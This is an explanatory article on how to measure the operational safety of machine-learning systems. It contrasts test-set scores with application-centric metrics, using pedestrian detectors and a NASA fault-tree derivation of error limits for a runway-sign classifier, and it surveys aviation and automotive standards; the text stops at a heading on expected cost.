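# Application-centric metrics for the operational safety and reliability of machine-learning systems

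## Learner-centric and application-centric metrics

Engineers usually judge a machine-learning model by its scores on data they kept back from training, such as accuracy, precision and recall. These scores are learner-centric metrics, which describe how well the model has learned. But anyone deciding whether to put the model into a car, an aircraft or a hospital needs to know how often the whole system will fail dangerously where it will operate. Application-centric metrics measure how a model will perform in a particular system, place and use.

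A pedestrian detector is a model that receives frames from a car's camera and reports where people are. A developer can use a set of labelled pictures to check in an afternoon whether it has learned well. Whether a car that relies on it will be safe on particular streets, at particular hours and at a particular speed also depends on the brakes, the other sensors, how many people cross in the dark, and what the car does when the detector's output is uncertain.

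### Terms and basic scores

The model is the trained function alone, which takes in pixels and reports the people it detects. An ML component is the model with the processing around it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), a paper on aircraft safety, distinguishes the two because their scores can differ. A component that combines several classifiers may be scored on the same metrics as each classifier and get different values. The system is everything that acts together on the road, including the planner, the brakes and sometimes a human driver.

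Safety means that the system does not cause unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University cites a definition of reliability from NIST, the US standards agency, under which an item is reliable if it does what its users require, without failing, over a stated period and in stated conditions. A system can have one of these properties without the other. A car that will not start is safe but unreliable. A detector can meet its specification every time and still be unsafe if the specification leaves out wheelchair users.

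The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which designers intend the system to work. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driving system designed only for freeways in daylight and good weather. An operational profile is the probability distribution of conditions or inputs in actual use. Two taxi fleets with the same ODD have different profiles if only one works mostly at night.

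Most test scores rest on the assumption that cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning they all come from one fixed distribution and no outcome affects another. Developers usually arrange this by shuffling one dataset and splitting it into training and test sets.

Suppose the detector classifies 10,000 image patches, 500 of which show a pedestrian. It finds 450 of the pedestrians (true positives, TP) and misses 50 (false negatives, FN). It raises 150 false alarms (false positives, FP) and correctly labels the other 9,350 patches as having no pedestrian (true negatives, TN). These four counts make up the confusion matrix, which is used to calculate the common scores.

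| Score | Formula | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | Share of all patches classified correctly | 98% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of reported pedestrians who are real | 75% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of real pedestrians whom the detector finds | 90% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 82% |

A detector that never reported anybody would reach 95% accuracy on these patches, because 9,500 of them are empty.

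Most detectors attach a confidence score to each output, and developers choose the threshold above which a score counts as a detection. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on that choice. To compute it, developers vary the threshold over its full range, plot recall against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), and measure the area under the resulting curve. A value of 1 means every pedestrian scored higher than every empty patch, and random guessing gives 0.5.

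### What research papers measure

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. A learner-centric evaluation uses the model to judge the learning algorithm behind it, typically to tell better learners from poorer ones. An application-centric evaluation is used to predict what will happen once the model joins an "ecosystem", the paper's term for the people and technical parts around the model. The paper compares the problem to choosing a drinking glass, where the right glass for a toddler is the wrong one for serving wine to a boss. Both kinds of evaluation are useful. A researcher comparing two training methods, for example, has good reason to hold the data fixed and ignore the conditions of deployment.

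Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 papers from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021, half on language and half on computer vision, to see which kind of evaluation researchers practise. Of these, 195 evaluated a model. Test data came from the same distribution as the training data in 175 papers, and 53 used other data, some of them in addition to the i.i.d. set. Only 26 papers gave error bars of any kind, and only 31 gave a test of statistical significance. None of the 73 papers from CVPR, the main vision conference, reported significance. Accuracy and closely related metrics were the most common, appearing in 76 papers. Few papers broke their results down by subgroup.

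The sample is small and covers only published research, which may differ from what carmakers do internally. Its relevance to safety depends on how closely developers follow research practice.

Those habits have not changed much since. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In medical imaging, where research is close to clinical use, *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined all 221 papers on image segmentation (outlining organs or tumours) from a major 2023 conference. More than half gave no measure of how performance varied, and only one gave a confidence interval. A follow-up, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025), found that accuracy was the most common metric in that conference's classification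 papers.

### Six steps from a street to a test score

Hutchinson and colleagues identified six assumptions that would have to hold for accuracy on a test set to settle whether a model suits an application. Each assumption replaces a broader quantity with a narrower one. Their shorthand, which is closer to pseudo-code than to algebra, begins with Understand(Model + Ecosystem). For the pedestrian detector, this covers everything a city would want to know before it let the car onto its streets.

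Under consequentialism, the evaluation becomes Utility(Model + Ecosystem), and evaluators judge the model by its direct effects alone. For a self-driving car, these are journeys completed and people hurt. Evaluators no longer consider whether the people in the training footage agreed to its use, what the workers who labelled it earned, or whether residents accept the cars.

Assuming abstractability from context reduces the goal to Utility(Ŷ, X, Y), where X is the camera frame, Y is whether a person is actually there, and Ŷ is the detector's output. This leaves out the rest of the car, including its stopping distance and the radar that might detect a person the camera missed, as well as the human supervisor, whose attention fades after weeks without an incident. For safety, this is probably the most damaging of the six assumptions, because a wrong classification hurts people only through what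 the car does.

Evaluators then set the frame aside once the detector has processed it, which leaves Utility(Ŷ, Y). Hutchinson and colleagues call this input myopia. A missed person on the pavement counts the same as a missed person on the crossing. A single recall figure also hides differences between groups of people. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images, with people labelled by age and gender and, in one set, by skin tone. On average, the share of children the detectors missed was 20.14% higher than the share of adults. Overall gaps by gender (1.19%) and skin tone (0.44%) were small, but at night the detectors missed more women than men. The age and gender labels covered only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely obscured, so the age and gender gaps come from fairly easy cases.

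Quantifiability is the belief that each outcome has a single numerical value and that values for different people can be averaged, as in E{Utility(ŷ, y)}, where E is the average and the lowercase letters refer to single cases. This puts a jolt from needless braking, a broken wrist and a death on one scale, so enough smooth rides can make up for the death. The passengers get the smooth rides, but people outside the car bear much of the risk.

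If all failures are treated as equivalent, the scale reduces to right and wrong, and utility becomes P(ŷ = y), the probability of a correct answer. The detector above made 50 misses and 150 false alarms. Another detector with 150 misses and 50 false alarms would have the same 98% accuracy but overlook three times as many people. Metrics for numerical outputs can also ignore such differences. If a pedestrian is 20 metres away, mean absolute error penalises estimates of 15 and 25 metres equally, though only the estimate of 25 makes the car brake too late.

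The last assumption, test data validity, is that P(ŷ = y) on the road is close to P(ŷ′ = y′), the same probability on the test sample. Footage from dry summer days does not justify this assumption for a car that will drive through winter. The National Academies list several causes of such a mismatch: training data may cover part of the ODD poorly, simulated scenes may differ from real ones, or cases that were rare in training may become common. The system can also change its surroundings. If people learn that the cars always stop, more people may step into the road.

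Few engineers would make all six assumptions at once, and Hutchinson and colleagues say they are not criticizing anyone that naive. They object that better evaluations tend to drop only one or two of the assumptions. A robustness test on shifted images drops the assumption of test data validity but may still count a false pedestrian detection as equal to a missed pedestrian. A fairness test that compares recall between groups accounts for the input and the type of error, but not for the car that the model is part of.

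They also question two popular scores. AUC averages over many thresholds, but a detector on the road runs at the one threshold its developers chose. F1 combines two rates that measure different things, so it is hard to interpret as a benefit to anyone. For applications, they prefer pairs of precision and recall at several thresholds.

Better metrics can help with the gaps that concern the surrounding system, the differences between inputs, the differences between errors, and the match between test and use. Other gaps have nothing to do with metrics. For example, even a well-estimated failure rate does not show whether the footage was gathered with consent.

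### The claim that such metrics are lacking

Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) adopted the distinction between learner-centric and application-centric metrics in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*. They wrote that established metrics exist for how well a model learns, but that to the best of their knowledge application-centric metrics are lacking, and research has yet to produce ones that accurately assess operational safety and reliability.

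They distinguish engineers who train models, and try to maximise performance on representative data, from test engineers, who want to know whether the system behaves as its users need. In practice both groups report the same scores, and so assume that a model that can learn can also apply what it learned to the task. The usual scores do not fully test that assumption.

A conventional program has to pass every test case, while an ML system passes if its overall score meets a threshold. The threshold limits how many cases can fail, but not which ones. The detector with 98% accuracy would meet a 97% threshold whether its 200 errors were all false alarms or included a miss for every child in the test set.

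Chandrasekaran and colleagues also point out that developers often compress a model to fit it onto a car's small computer, by storing the model's internal numbers less precisely. The compressed version can be less accurate, slower or less robust than the original, so the original's laboratory score may not apply to the version in the car. Existing measures of whether a test set is thorough enough do not solve this problem, because they compare the test data with the training data and do not take the operating environment into account.

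Chandrasekaran and colleagues make the claim only to the best of their knowledge and don't support it with a count of papers. Two years later, the National Academies similarly described application-centric evaluation of ML systems as "largely a green field". This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues take the distinction between learner-centric and application-centric metrics from Hutchinson and colleagues, and the National Academies cite both. According to the National Academies, safety engineers already have measures for conventional software components, such as inherent failure rates and system availability, but these are hard to relate to a model that nobody can fully specify and whose accuracy changes with its surroundings.

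Their report is more useful for what it asks researchers to build. Few public datasets exist for safety-critical uses, and the National Academies want new ones that divide a task into scenarios and grade the harm that could result in each. Developers would then train the component until its risk, the product of probability and harm, stays below a set tolerance for every plausible mix of scenarios. One way to write the condition is

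Σ p(s) × e(s) × h(s) ≤ tolerated risk,

where p(s) is how often scenario s occurs, e(s) the chance of failure in it and h(s) the harm from a failure.

Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. A miss at night does three times the harm, because the car hits people at higher speed, and the tolerated risk is 0.05 on a scale where a daytime miss counts as 1. If 5% of encounters happen at night, the risk is 0.95 × 0.01 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.20 × 3, or about 0.04, and the detector passes. If 20% happen at night, the risk is about 0.13, and it fails. The average miss rate rises from roughly 2% to 5%, which gives little indication of how much the risk has increased. A developer who had to keep the risk within the limit for both mixes would have to improve the detector at night. Ordinary training does little to achieve this, because learning algorithms reduce the average error,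 and rare cases hardly affect it.

Three years after the claim, evidence from systems in service is still limited. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of how organisations monitor models after release, found that evaluations concentrate on model performance, data quality and operational measures such as latency (the delay before an answer). It found much less evidence about how monitoring affects the people who use it or business outcomes.

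### Why robustness and calibration scores do not close the gap

Researchers have long known that accuracy is not enough, so they have added other scores. A model that does well on all of them may still be unfit for use.

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, examined more than 500 image classifiers, 234 of them published by other researchers and 287 newly trained. The models identified animal species in photographs from camera traps, land use in satellite images, or breast cancer in tissue samples. Each received five scores:

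- accuracy on new data from the training distribution;
- robustness to distribution shift, which is accuracy on changed data divided by ordinary accuracy, averaged over three kinds of change;
- adversarial robustness, the corresponding ratio after an attacker has altered the pixels very slightly in order to cause errors;
- calibration, or how closely the model's stated confidence matches the frequency with which it is right;
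- detection of inputs from outside the model's domain, measured by AUC.

The team then checked whether models that did well on one score also did well on another. To remove the effect of the training method, they sorted the models into seven groups by method and subtracted each group's average. For most pairs of scores R² was below 0.2, meaning that a straight-line relation with one score accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. The exceptions were that robustness to shift went together with calibration on all three tasks, and accuracy had a weak negative relation with adversarial robustness. Otherwise, a developer who improves one of these properties has little reason to expect the others to improve. CSET, which funded the work, inferred that unmeasured properties, including real-world performance, might not improve either, but the study did not follow any system into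 service.

A later study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), scored 326 image classifiers on nine qualities and found that most of the qualities improve together. Calibration was the main exception, with no significant relation to accuracy under attack or on corrupted images. These results are compatible with those of Corso and colleagues. *Beyond Accuracy* compared all its models at once, so a training method that raises several qualities shows up as a correlation between them. Corso and colleagues removed that effect before comparing the metrics, and they too found methods that raised most scores, such as combining several models or starting from one already trained on a large dataset. Their finding that the metrics are "largely independent" therefore applies to models built in similar ways and may not hold for neural networks in general.

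A model could do well on every score and still be unfit for the road, so the case for application-centric metrics does not depend on who is right about the correlations. Robustness to shift is a ratio, so a detector that is right 60% of the time in both sunshine and rain gets a perfect 1. A useless model can also be perfectly calibrated. In the test set above, 5% of the patches show a pedestrian, so a detector that gave every patch a 5% chance of containing one would be exactly calibrated on that set but would never find a pedestrian.

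Corso and colleagues combined their five scores into a single reliability score between 0 and 1, but they set no pass mark because the acceptable level depends on the setting. They note that aviation can require no more than one failure in a billion hours, while some medical settings tolerate far more failures when the alternative is also risky. The reliability score is not a failure rate, so a score of 0.8 cannot be compared with either standard. They add that safety is a property of the complete system in its surroundings, which none of the five scores covers.

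Learner-centric scores can support a safety argument. The National Academies want every ML component to report calibrated uncertainty so that, for example, a car can slow down and collect better images when its vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. Whether this makes the car safer depends on how it brakes and how often the situation arises.

### Four questions for any candidate metric

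NIST defines reliability in terms of a required performance, a set of conditions and a period of time. Anyone who estimates reliability from a limited test must also state how certain the estimate is. These requirements give four questions to ask about any metric meant to describe safety in use, applied here to the detector's recall of 90%.

Recall counts each overlooked patch as a failure. A safety engineer cares about hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car closing on an undetected person with too little room to stop. At city speeds, missing a person at 200 metres and detecting them at 150 is not a hazard. A false alarm that makes the car brake hard on a freeway may well be one, but recall does not count false alarms.

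Recall weights different conditions in proportion to how often they appear in the test set. If a tenth of the pedestrians in the test set appear at night, but a third of those the car will meet do, then the 90% figure does not apply to the conditions in which the car will operate. Weighting the conditions as they occur in use requires an operational profile, or at least a range of profiles like the one the National Academies have in mind.

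Metrics also differ in how they measure exposure, which is the amount of use over which failures accumulate, such as miles, flights or patients. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector has a recall of 90% per frame, its camera takes ten frames a second, and a person stays in view for three seconds. The detector then has 30 chances to detect that person. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the probability of missing all 30 would be 0.1 to the power of 30, which is negligible. If the cause is a dark coat at night, the detector will probably miss the same person in all 30 frames, and up to one pedestrian in ten could go entirely undetected. Recall is 90% in both cases, so calculating failures per hour requires knowing how misses are correlated across frames, as well as how many people the car meets in an hour.

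The uncertainty of a performance estimate depends on how many independent cases it is based on. Finding 450 out of 500 pedestrians gives a 95% confidence interval from about 87% to 93% if the 500 cases are independent. If they are 50 people, each photographed ten times with the same result every time, the interval is about three times as wide. According to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to submit confidence intervals with the performance figures for AI-enabled medical devices. The interval matters more when the target is stricter. For example, a thousand hours of driving without a failure is almost no evidence that a system meets a limit of one failure in a billion hours.

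## Deriving a model's error limit from a system safety objective

Aircraft engineers have long derived the reliability required of individual parts from an acceptable rate of hazardous events. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, by Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center, extends this method to a trained model. It derives a limit on the model's miss rate from the harm a miss could do, which sets a target for an ordinary score such as recall in one particular use.

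### Dividing an objective with a fault tree

In civil aviation, a safety objective is an upper limit on the average probability of a hazardous event, per flight or per flight hour. The worse the credible outcome, the lower the limit. For example, US guidance for small aircraft limits an event with minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, to a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour, or once in a thousand hours.

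Engineers use a fault tree to divide that probability among the parts of the system. The hazardous event is at the top, and branches lead down to the failures that could cause it. Where any one of several failures is enough, an OR gate joins them and their probabilities roughly add up. For example, if a broken display, a failed computer or a missed sign can each make a cockpit alert fail, limits of 3×10⁻⁴, 3×10⁻⁴ and 4×10⁻⁴ would together use up an objective of 10⁻³.

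When several failures must happen together, an AND gate joins them, and their probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. Two detectors that each fail 3% of the time would then both fail just under once in a thousand times. If ice covers both cameras, the failures are not independent and the probability that both fail is higher.

Engineers assign the budgets from the top down, partly by rules of thumb, then calculate back up the tree to check that the total stays within the objective.

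### Why software has no failure probability

Traditionally, only hardware receives such a budget, because its parts wear out or break at rates that manufacturers can measure. A program does not wear out, and it always produces the same result from the same input and state, so a programming error is either there from the start or absent.

The aviation guidelines for software (DO-178C) and for programmable hardware (DO-254) therefore avoid failure probabilities. Developers instead follow a process of requirements, reviews and tests to find and correct errors. The process is stricter at higher development assurance levels (DALs). The highest level, A, is for functions whose failure would have the worst consequences. Engineers leave programming errors out of the fault tree.

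This process does not suit trained models well. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that engineers cannot trace a network's internal numbers back to written requirements, as they do with lines of code. Test coverage, the share of a program that the tests have run, also becomes meaningless. Almost every input exercises the whole network to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage.

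Specialists disagree about whether a model's errors count as random. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by experts from aviation, rail and car companies, called learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic". Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. Training involves chance, but a model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer for the same image.

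Pai accepts that the trained model is deterministic and finds the randomness in its inputs. The probability of an error is

P(error) = Σ 1(x) × P(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs, P(x) is how often input x occurs in use, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The model is fixed, but the images that reach it vary from flight to flight, and this gives its errors a frequency that can go into a fault tree.

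The same reasoning would apply to a conventional program with a bug, since only some inputs trigger it. In practice, though, developers fix a bug once they find it, while they release a trained model knowing that it will get some share of its inputs wrong.

The joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing aviation's standard for machine learning has stayed closer to tradition. According to the two bodies' slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a deployed model is software that is either correct or incorrect, and only the hardware around it fails at random. The committee also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. These two positions are compatible if the requirement includes the error limit. A detector that is allowed to miss 10% of images is then "correct" as long as it misses no more than that, but someone still has to justify the 10% limit.

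### From a missing alert to a missed image

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots taxiing towards a No Entry sign, which marks an area closed to aircraft. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) had already analysed the system in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. A neural network classifies each image from a camera on the aircraft as showing the sign or not. A simple rule then combines the results from 12 images, and the system alerts the crew if the rule confirms a sign. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai considers only the alert.

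The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres a second, and the system has to work with signs up to 85 metres away. At that speed, the aircraft travels 46 metres in the three seconds a pilot takes to react, and it needs another 20 metres to stop. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images.

A missing alert counts as minor because pilots still have to watch for signs themselves, and the system only helps if they are distracted. The objective for the alert is therefore 10⁻³ per flight hour. Within the fault tree, the limit for failures to detect a sign is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, so the limit for each is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, although the calculation covers one approach to one sign.

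Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, in which Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. An alert can be missing even when every device is working, because the network did not recognise the sign. The crew then has no warning that anything is wrong.

The rule confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images are hits, in any order, so 7 misses are enough to lose it. Let p be the miss rate, the probability that the network misses the sign in a single image. If every image has the same miss rate and the misses are independent, the number of misses M follows a binomial distribution:

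P(M ≥ 7) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12.

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. In two of the paper's formulas, the last exponent is misprinted as n − 1, where n is the number of images. It should be n − i, since only that reproduces the paper's results.

With a miss rate of 0.1, exactly seven misses can occur in 792 ways, each with a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, which gives about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Eight or more misses add about 0.3 × 10⁻⁵. The probability of missing a sign is therefore about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 20,000, a quarter of what the objective allows. It reaches the allowed limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at a miss rate of about 0.124.

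Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, so the network needs a recall of at least 90% on test images that contain a sign. This figure follows from the severity of a missing alert, the number of signs per flight and the rule that combines the images, and it changes if any of them changes. The pedestrian detector in the previous section had the same recall, but nothing connected its recall to what would happen on the road.

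Pai also limits the share of misses within one set of 12 images to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation. This would be too strict as a limit on every approach, because a detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed it, by missing three or more images, on about 11% of approaches.

The same detector can need a much lower miss rate if the aircraft relies on it more heavily. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), an earlier study of such a detector, compares several uses. Failures have minor effects when the detector only shows signs to a pilot who remains in full control, but the system may need DAL B or even A if the detector's output helps steer an autonomous aircraft.

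Suppose such a use made the objective a million times stricter, at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per approach. The binomial formula would then allow a miss rate of about 0.016, only eight times lower than before. A failure takes at least seven misses, so its probability falls with roughly the seventh power of the miss rate. Such a large gain in safety from a much smaller reduction in the miss rate depends entirely on the assumption that the misses are independent.

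### How many test images the limit requires

A team can't observe the true miss rate and has to estimate it from a sample. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often the average of independent, bounded measurements strays far from its true value. For η test images,

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ηε²).

The right-hand side has to be no larger than δ, the accepted chance of a misleading test. Solving for η gives

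η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The true miss rate may be as high as 0.124 and the measured rate as high as 0.1, a gap of 0.024. Pai sets the allowed error, ε, to half that gap, 0.012, and δ to 0.001. Dividing ln(2,000), about 7.601, by 2ε², which is 0.000288, shows that the team needs 26,393 images. If the detector misses 10% of them, the true miss rate is very probably below 0.112, and the binomial formula then gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴.

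The sample is large mainly because ε is small. Halving ε quadruples the number of images needed, and setting it to the whole gap of 0.024 would take only about 6,600. Hoeffding's inequality is also pessimistic, since it holds for any distribution of bounded measurements. Pai notes that a normal approximation would need fewer images. With the original ε and δ and a miss rate of 0.1, it would need about 6,800.

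Pai chose δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but δ is the chance that a test misleads the engineers, whereas the objective concerns the chance that the detector misses a sign. The fault tree does not determine how large δ may be.

The 26,393 images must also be independent and representative of the airports, weather and light in which the aircraft will operate. If a team kept the images independent by taking only one from each approach, it would need more than 13,000 flights with two signs each.

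### When one cause spoils all the images

As with the pedestrian in a dark coat, misses in consecutive images often share a cause, such as low sun behind the sign. Here we can calculate how much this matters for the safety objective. The table applies the rule of six hits in 12 to four imaginary detectors.

| How misses occur during an approach | Average miss rate | Probability of missing the sign |
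|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 10% | 0.005% |
| 60% of images in the 2% of approaches with strong glare, about 9% otherwise | 10% | 1.3% |
| In all 12 images or in none | 10% | 10% |
| Always in the first five images, never in the last seven | 42% | 0% |

The objective allows 0.02%. The first three detectors have the same recall, but the second is at 67 times that limit and the third at 500 times. Even if the 12 images were all detected or all missed together in only 0.15% of approaches, and were independent in the rest, the detector would reach the limit.

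The fourth detector misses signs when they are distant but recognises them when they are near, so it never misses a sign altogether. Its error rate is still far above the 10% limit. Meeting the limit is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a detector to be safe.

Pai concedes that consecutive images are correlated, which violates the binomial model's assumption of independence, but replies that this assumption is used only to set the requirements, not to verify them. Engineers have to test the finished component on real, correlated sequences against all the requirements, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for a complete approach. Pai also argues that random misses lie between perfect detection and consistent failure. Limits derived from random misses would then meet the objective "by construction" and be the tolerable worst case.

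Relying on verification is sound, because a test on complete approaches would reveal the problem with the second and third detectors, whatever their recall. But the claim that the limits meet the objective by construction assumes the point in dispute. A miss rate of 10% meets the objective if misses are independent, but random failure isn't the worst case, because consistent failure is worse.

The guarantee is much weaker without an assumption about how misses depend on each other. A miss rate of p means an average of 12p misses per approach. Since each failure requires at least seven misses, the probability of failure can be as high as 12p/7. To guarantee 2 × 10⁻⁴, the miss rate would have to stay below about 0.00012, a thousand times lower than 0.124. The limit for a real detector will lie somewhere between these two values, and finding it requires data from complete approaches.

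The 10% figure is therefore best used as a design target before developers have a whole system to test. Meeting it is weak evidence that the system is safe, and using it may not save much testing. A team that took each of its 26,393 images from a different approach could test those approaches directly. About 15,000 approaches without a missed sign would support the objective with 95% confidence.

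Another reason Pai gives for regarding the requirements as conservative is that the system has a single chain of camera, network and controller, with no backup. The budget for the network is therefore stricter than it would be in a design with redundant parts. This argument is reasonable for the 2 × 10⁻⁴ figure, but it doesn't justify deriving a miss rate per image from that figure.

### False alarms and the number of hits

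Pai's calculation covers only approaches where a sign is present and assumes that the scene contains nothing else the network could mistake for a No Entry sign, so it leaves out false positives. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic and proposes a model with more than two outcomes per image as the next step.

The omission matters because an unnecessary alert is also a malfunction, with the same objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The number of hits the rule requires affects both kinds of error. By the binomial formula, requiring seven hits lowers the permitted miss rate to about 0.083, while requiring only five raises it to about 0.172. A team that considered only misses would therefore require as few hits as possible.

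Suppose the network reports a sign in 5% of images that contain none, again independently. If an alert requires six hits, a set of 12 such images causes a false alarm about once in 90,000 times. If it requires five, the rate is about once in 5,400, or 17 times as high. A ten-minute taxi includes hundreds of these 1.2-second windows, so even the lower rate could exceed the objective for the alert.

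The number of hits required also explains most of the difference between the two analyses of this system. Dmitriev and colleagues permitted a miss rate of 0.19, well above Pai's 0.124, with a rule that needed only five hits. They used the Poisson distribution, which describes counts with no fixed maximum, although they recognised that the binomial is more precise for a fixed number of images. Pai considers their justification for both choices weak.

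At a miss rate of 0.19 with five hits required, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the objective. Using the binomial formula but still requiring five hits would lower the permitted miss rate from 0.19 to 0.172. Requiring a sixth hit as well lowers it to 0.124. A recall target is therefore meaningful only with the rule that turns single detections into an alert, and two competent teams working on the same aircraft can reach different targets.

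The method also needs outputs that are either right or wrong, but many models estimate a quantity, such as a distance or a change of course, and always have some error. For these models, *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, proposes the exceedance rate, the share of predictions whose error is above a set threshold. Its example is a model that predicts trajectory changes in a runway alignment system. An exceedance rate is closer to a failure rate than mean error is, because the mean can stay low when a few dangerous errors are averaged with many small ones. The thesis leaves converting the exceedance rate to a failure probability per flight hour to future work.

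### What aviation standards ask for

No aviation standard yet gives a general method for deriving these limits. In Europe, the closest thing is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) guidance on what it calls learning assurance. In the second issue of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024, EASA expects applicants to choose suitable performance metrics, test the model on independent data that reflect its operating conditions, and quantify how much worse the model might perform on new data than in development. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and will not accept any in components at DAL A or B.

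So applicants choose their own metrics and targets. Pai objects that the guidance does not explain how to derive a performance requirement from a safety objective, which metrics to choose, or what range of values is acceptable.

A regulator could approve a procedure for calculating the required recall, including how to deal with correlated errors. It would be unreasonable to expect the regulator to set a single figure, because the required recall depends on the number of images, the confirmation rule and the consequences of a miss.

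EASA published a proposed third issue in June 2026 and took comments until August 12 (EASA, 2026). The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that operate without a person present. EASA's September briefing for Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026) describes a clear link to the aviation safety assessment as part of AI assurance. It suggests that regulators ask applicants how their evidence connects to that assessment, but gives no target values.

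Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was still moving towards such requirements in September 2026.

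The industry standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and expected to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on December 31, 2026, with use cases due in mid-2027. Those worked examples may matter most to an engineer who needs to derive an error limit. Pai's work has informed the committee, but it is not yet known how much of the method will appear in the published documents.

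As of the August 2025 draft, the first edition would cover only models that learn from labelled data before release. Developers would still have to carry out the usual hazard assessment, and could use the standard only if that assessment called for DAL C or a less stringent level. The runway-sign alert would qualify because its failures are minor, but an autonomous aircraft that relied on the same network might not.

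The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead works case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace on a small neural network that suggests the best cruising altitude. The pilot may ignore the suggestion, so the function needs only DAL D. Collins submitted test results to show that the model meets its accuracy and reliability requirements. Such an agreement defines sufficient evidence for one low-risk function, but it gives other applicants little help in deriving an error limit for a riskier one.

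More critical uses are still a research topic. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, written for an FAA-sponsored project, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) built a safety argument for a hypothetical system that uses camera images to steer an aircraft towards the centre line after landing. They assigned the system to DAL A to make the analysis demanding. They warn that existing standards may not be adequate for such systems. Their approach connects properties such as accuracy and robustness to hazards through structured arguments that the system does what its users intend, does it correctly and has no unacceptable side effects.

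### What automotive standards ask for

Carmakers face the same problem under different standards. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation, such as when low sun blinds a camera. Manufacturers set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate, and then a validation target, such as a number of test hours, to show that they have met it. The standard does not specify either value.

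ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, then select properties and metrics to match. Like ISO 21448, it contains no general limit on a detector's error rate. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, relies more on indicators that companies track in service.

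Researchers have proposed validation targets for pedestrian detectors and given reasons for the metrics and values they chose. Pai reviewed this work and found little explanation of how the values follow from safety objectives.

The derivation is harder for a car than for the runway-sign alert. A carmaker would need an acceptable accident rate, the number of pedestrians the car meets in an hour, and the share of missed detections that other sensors or the brakes make harmless. Airports use standard signs, and Pai could assume two signs per flight and a fixed stopping distance. Pedestrians vary far more in number, appearance and behaviour, and a missed detection that is harmless at 10 kilometres an hour can be fatal at 50.

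## Weighing classification errors by their cost

A fault tree can set a limit on how often a detector may miss something, but not on how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one miss. Moving the model's threshold usually reduces one type of error and increases the other. To choose between two thresholds or two models, someone has to decide how much worse one error is than the other. Medical statisticians have developed metrics that include this decision.

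### Expected cost

Expected cost is the average harm from errors per case:

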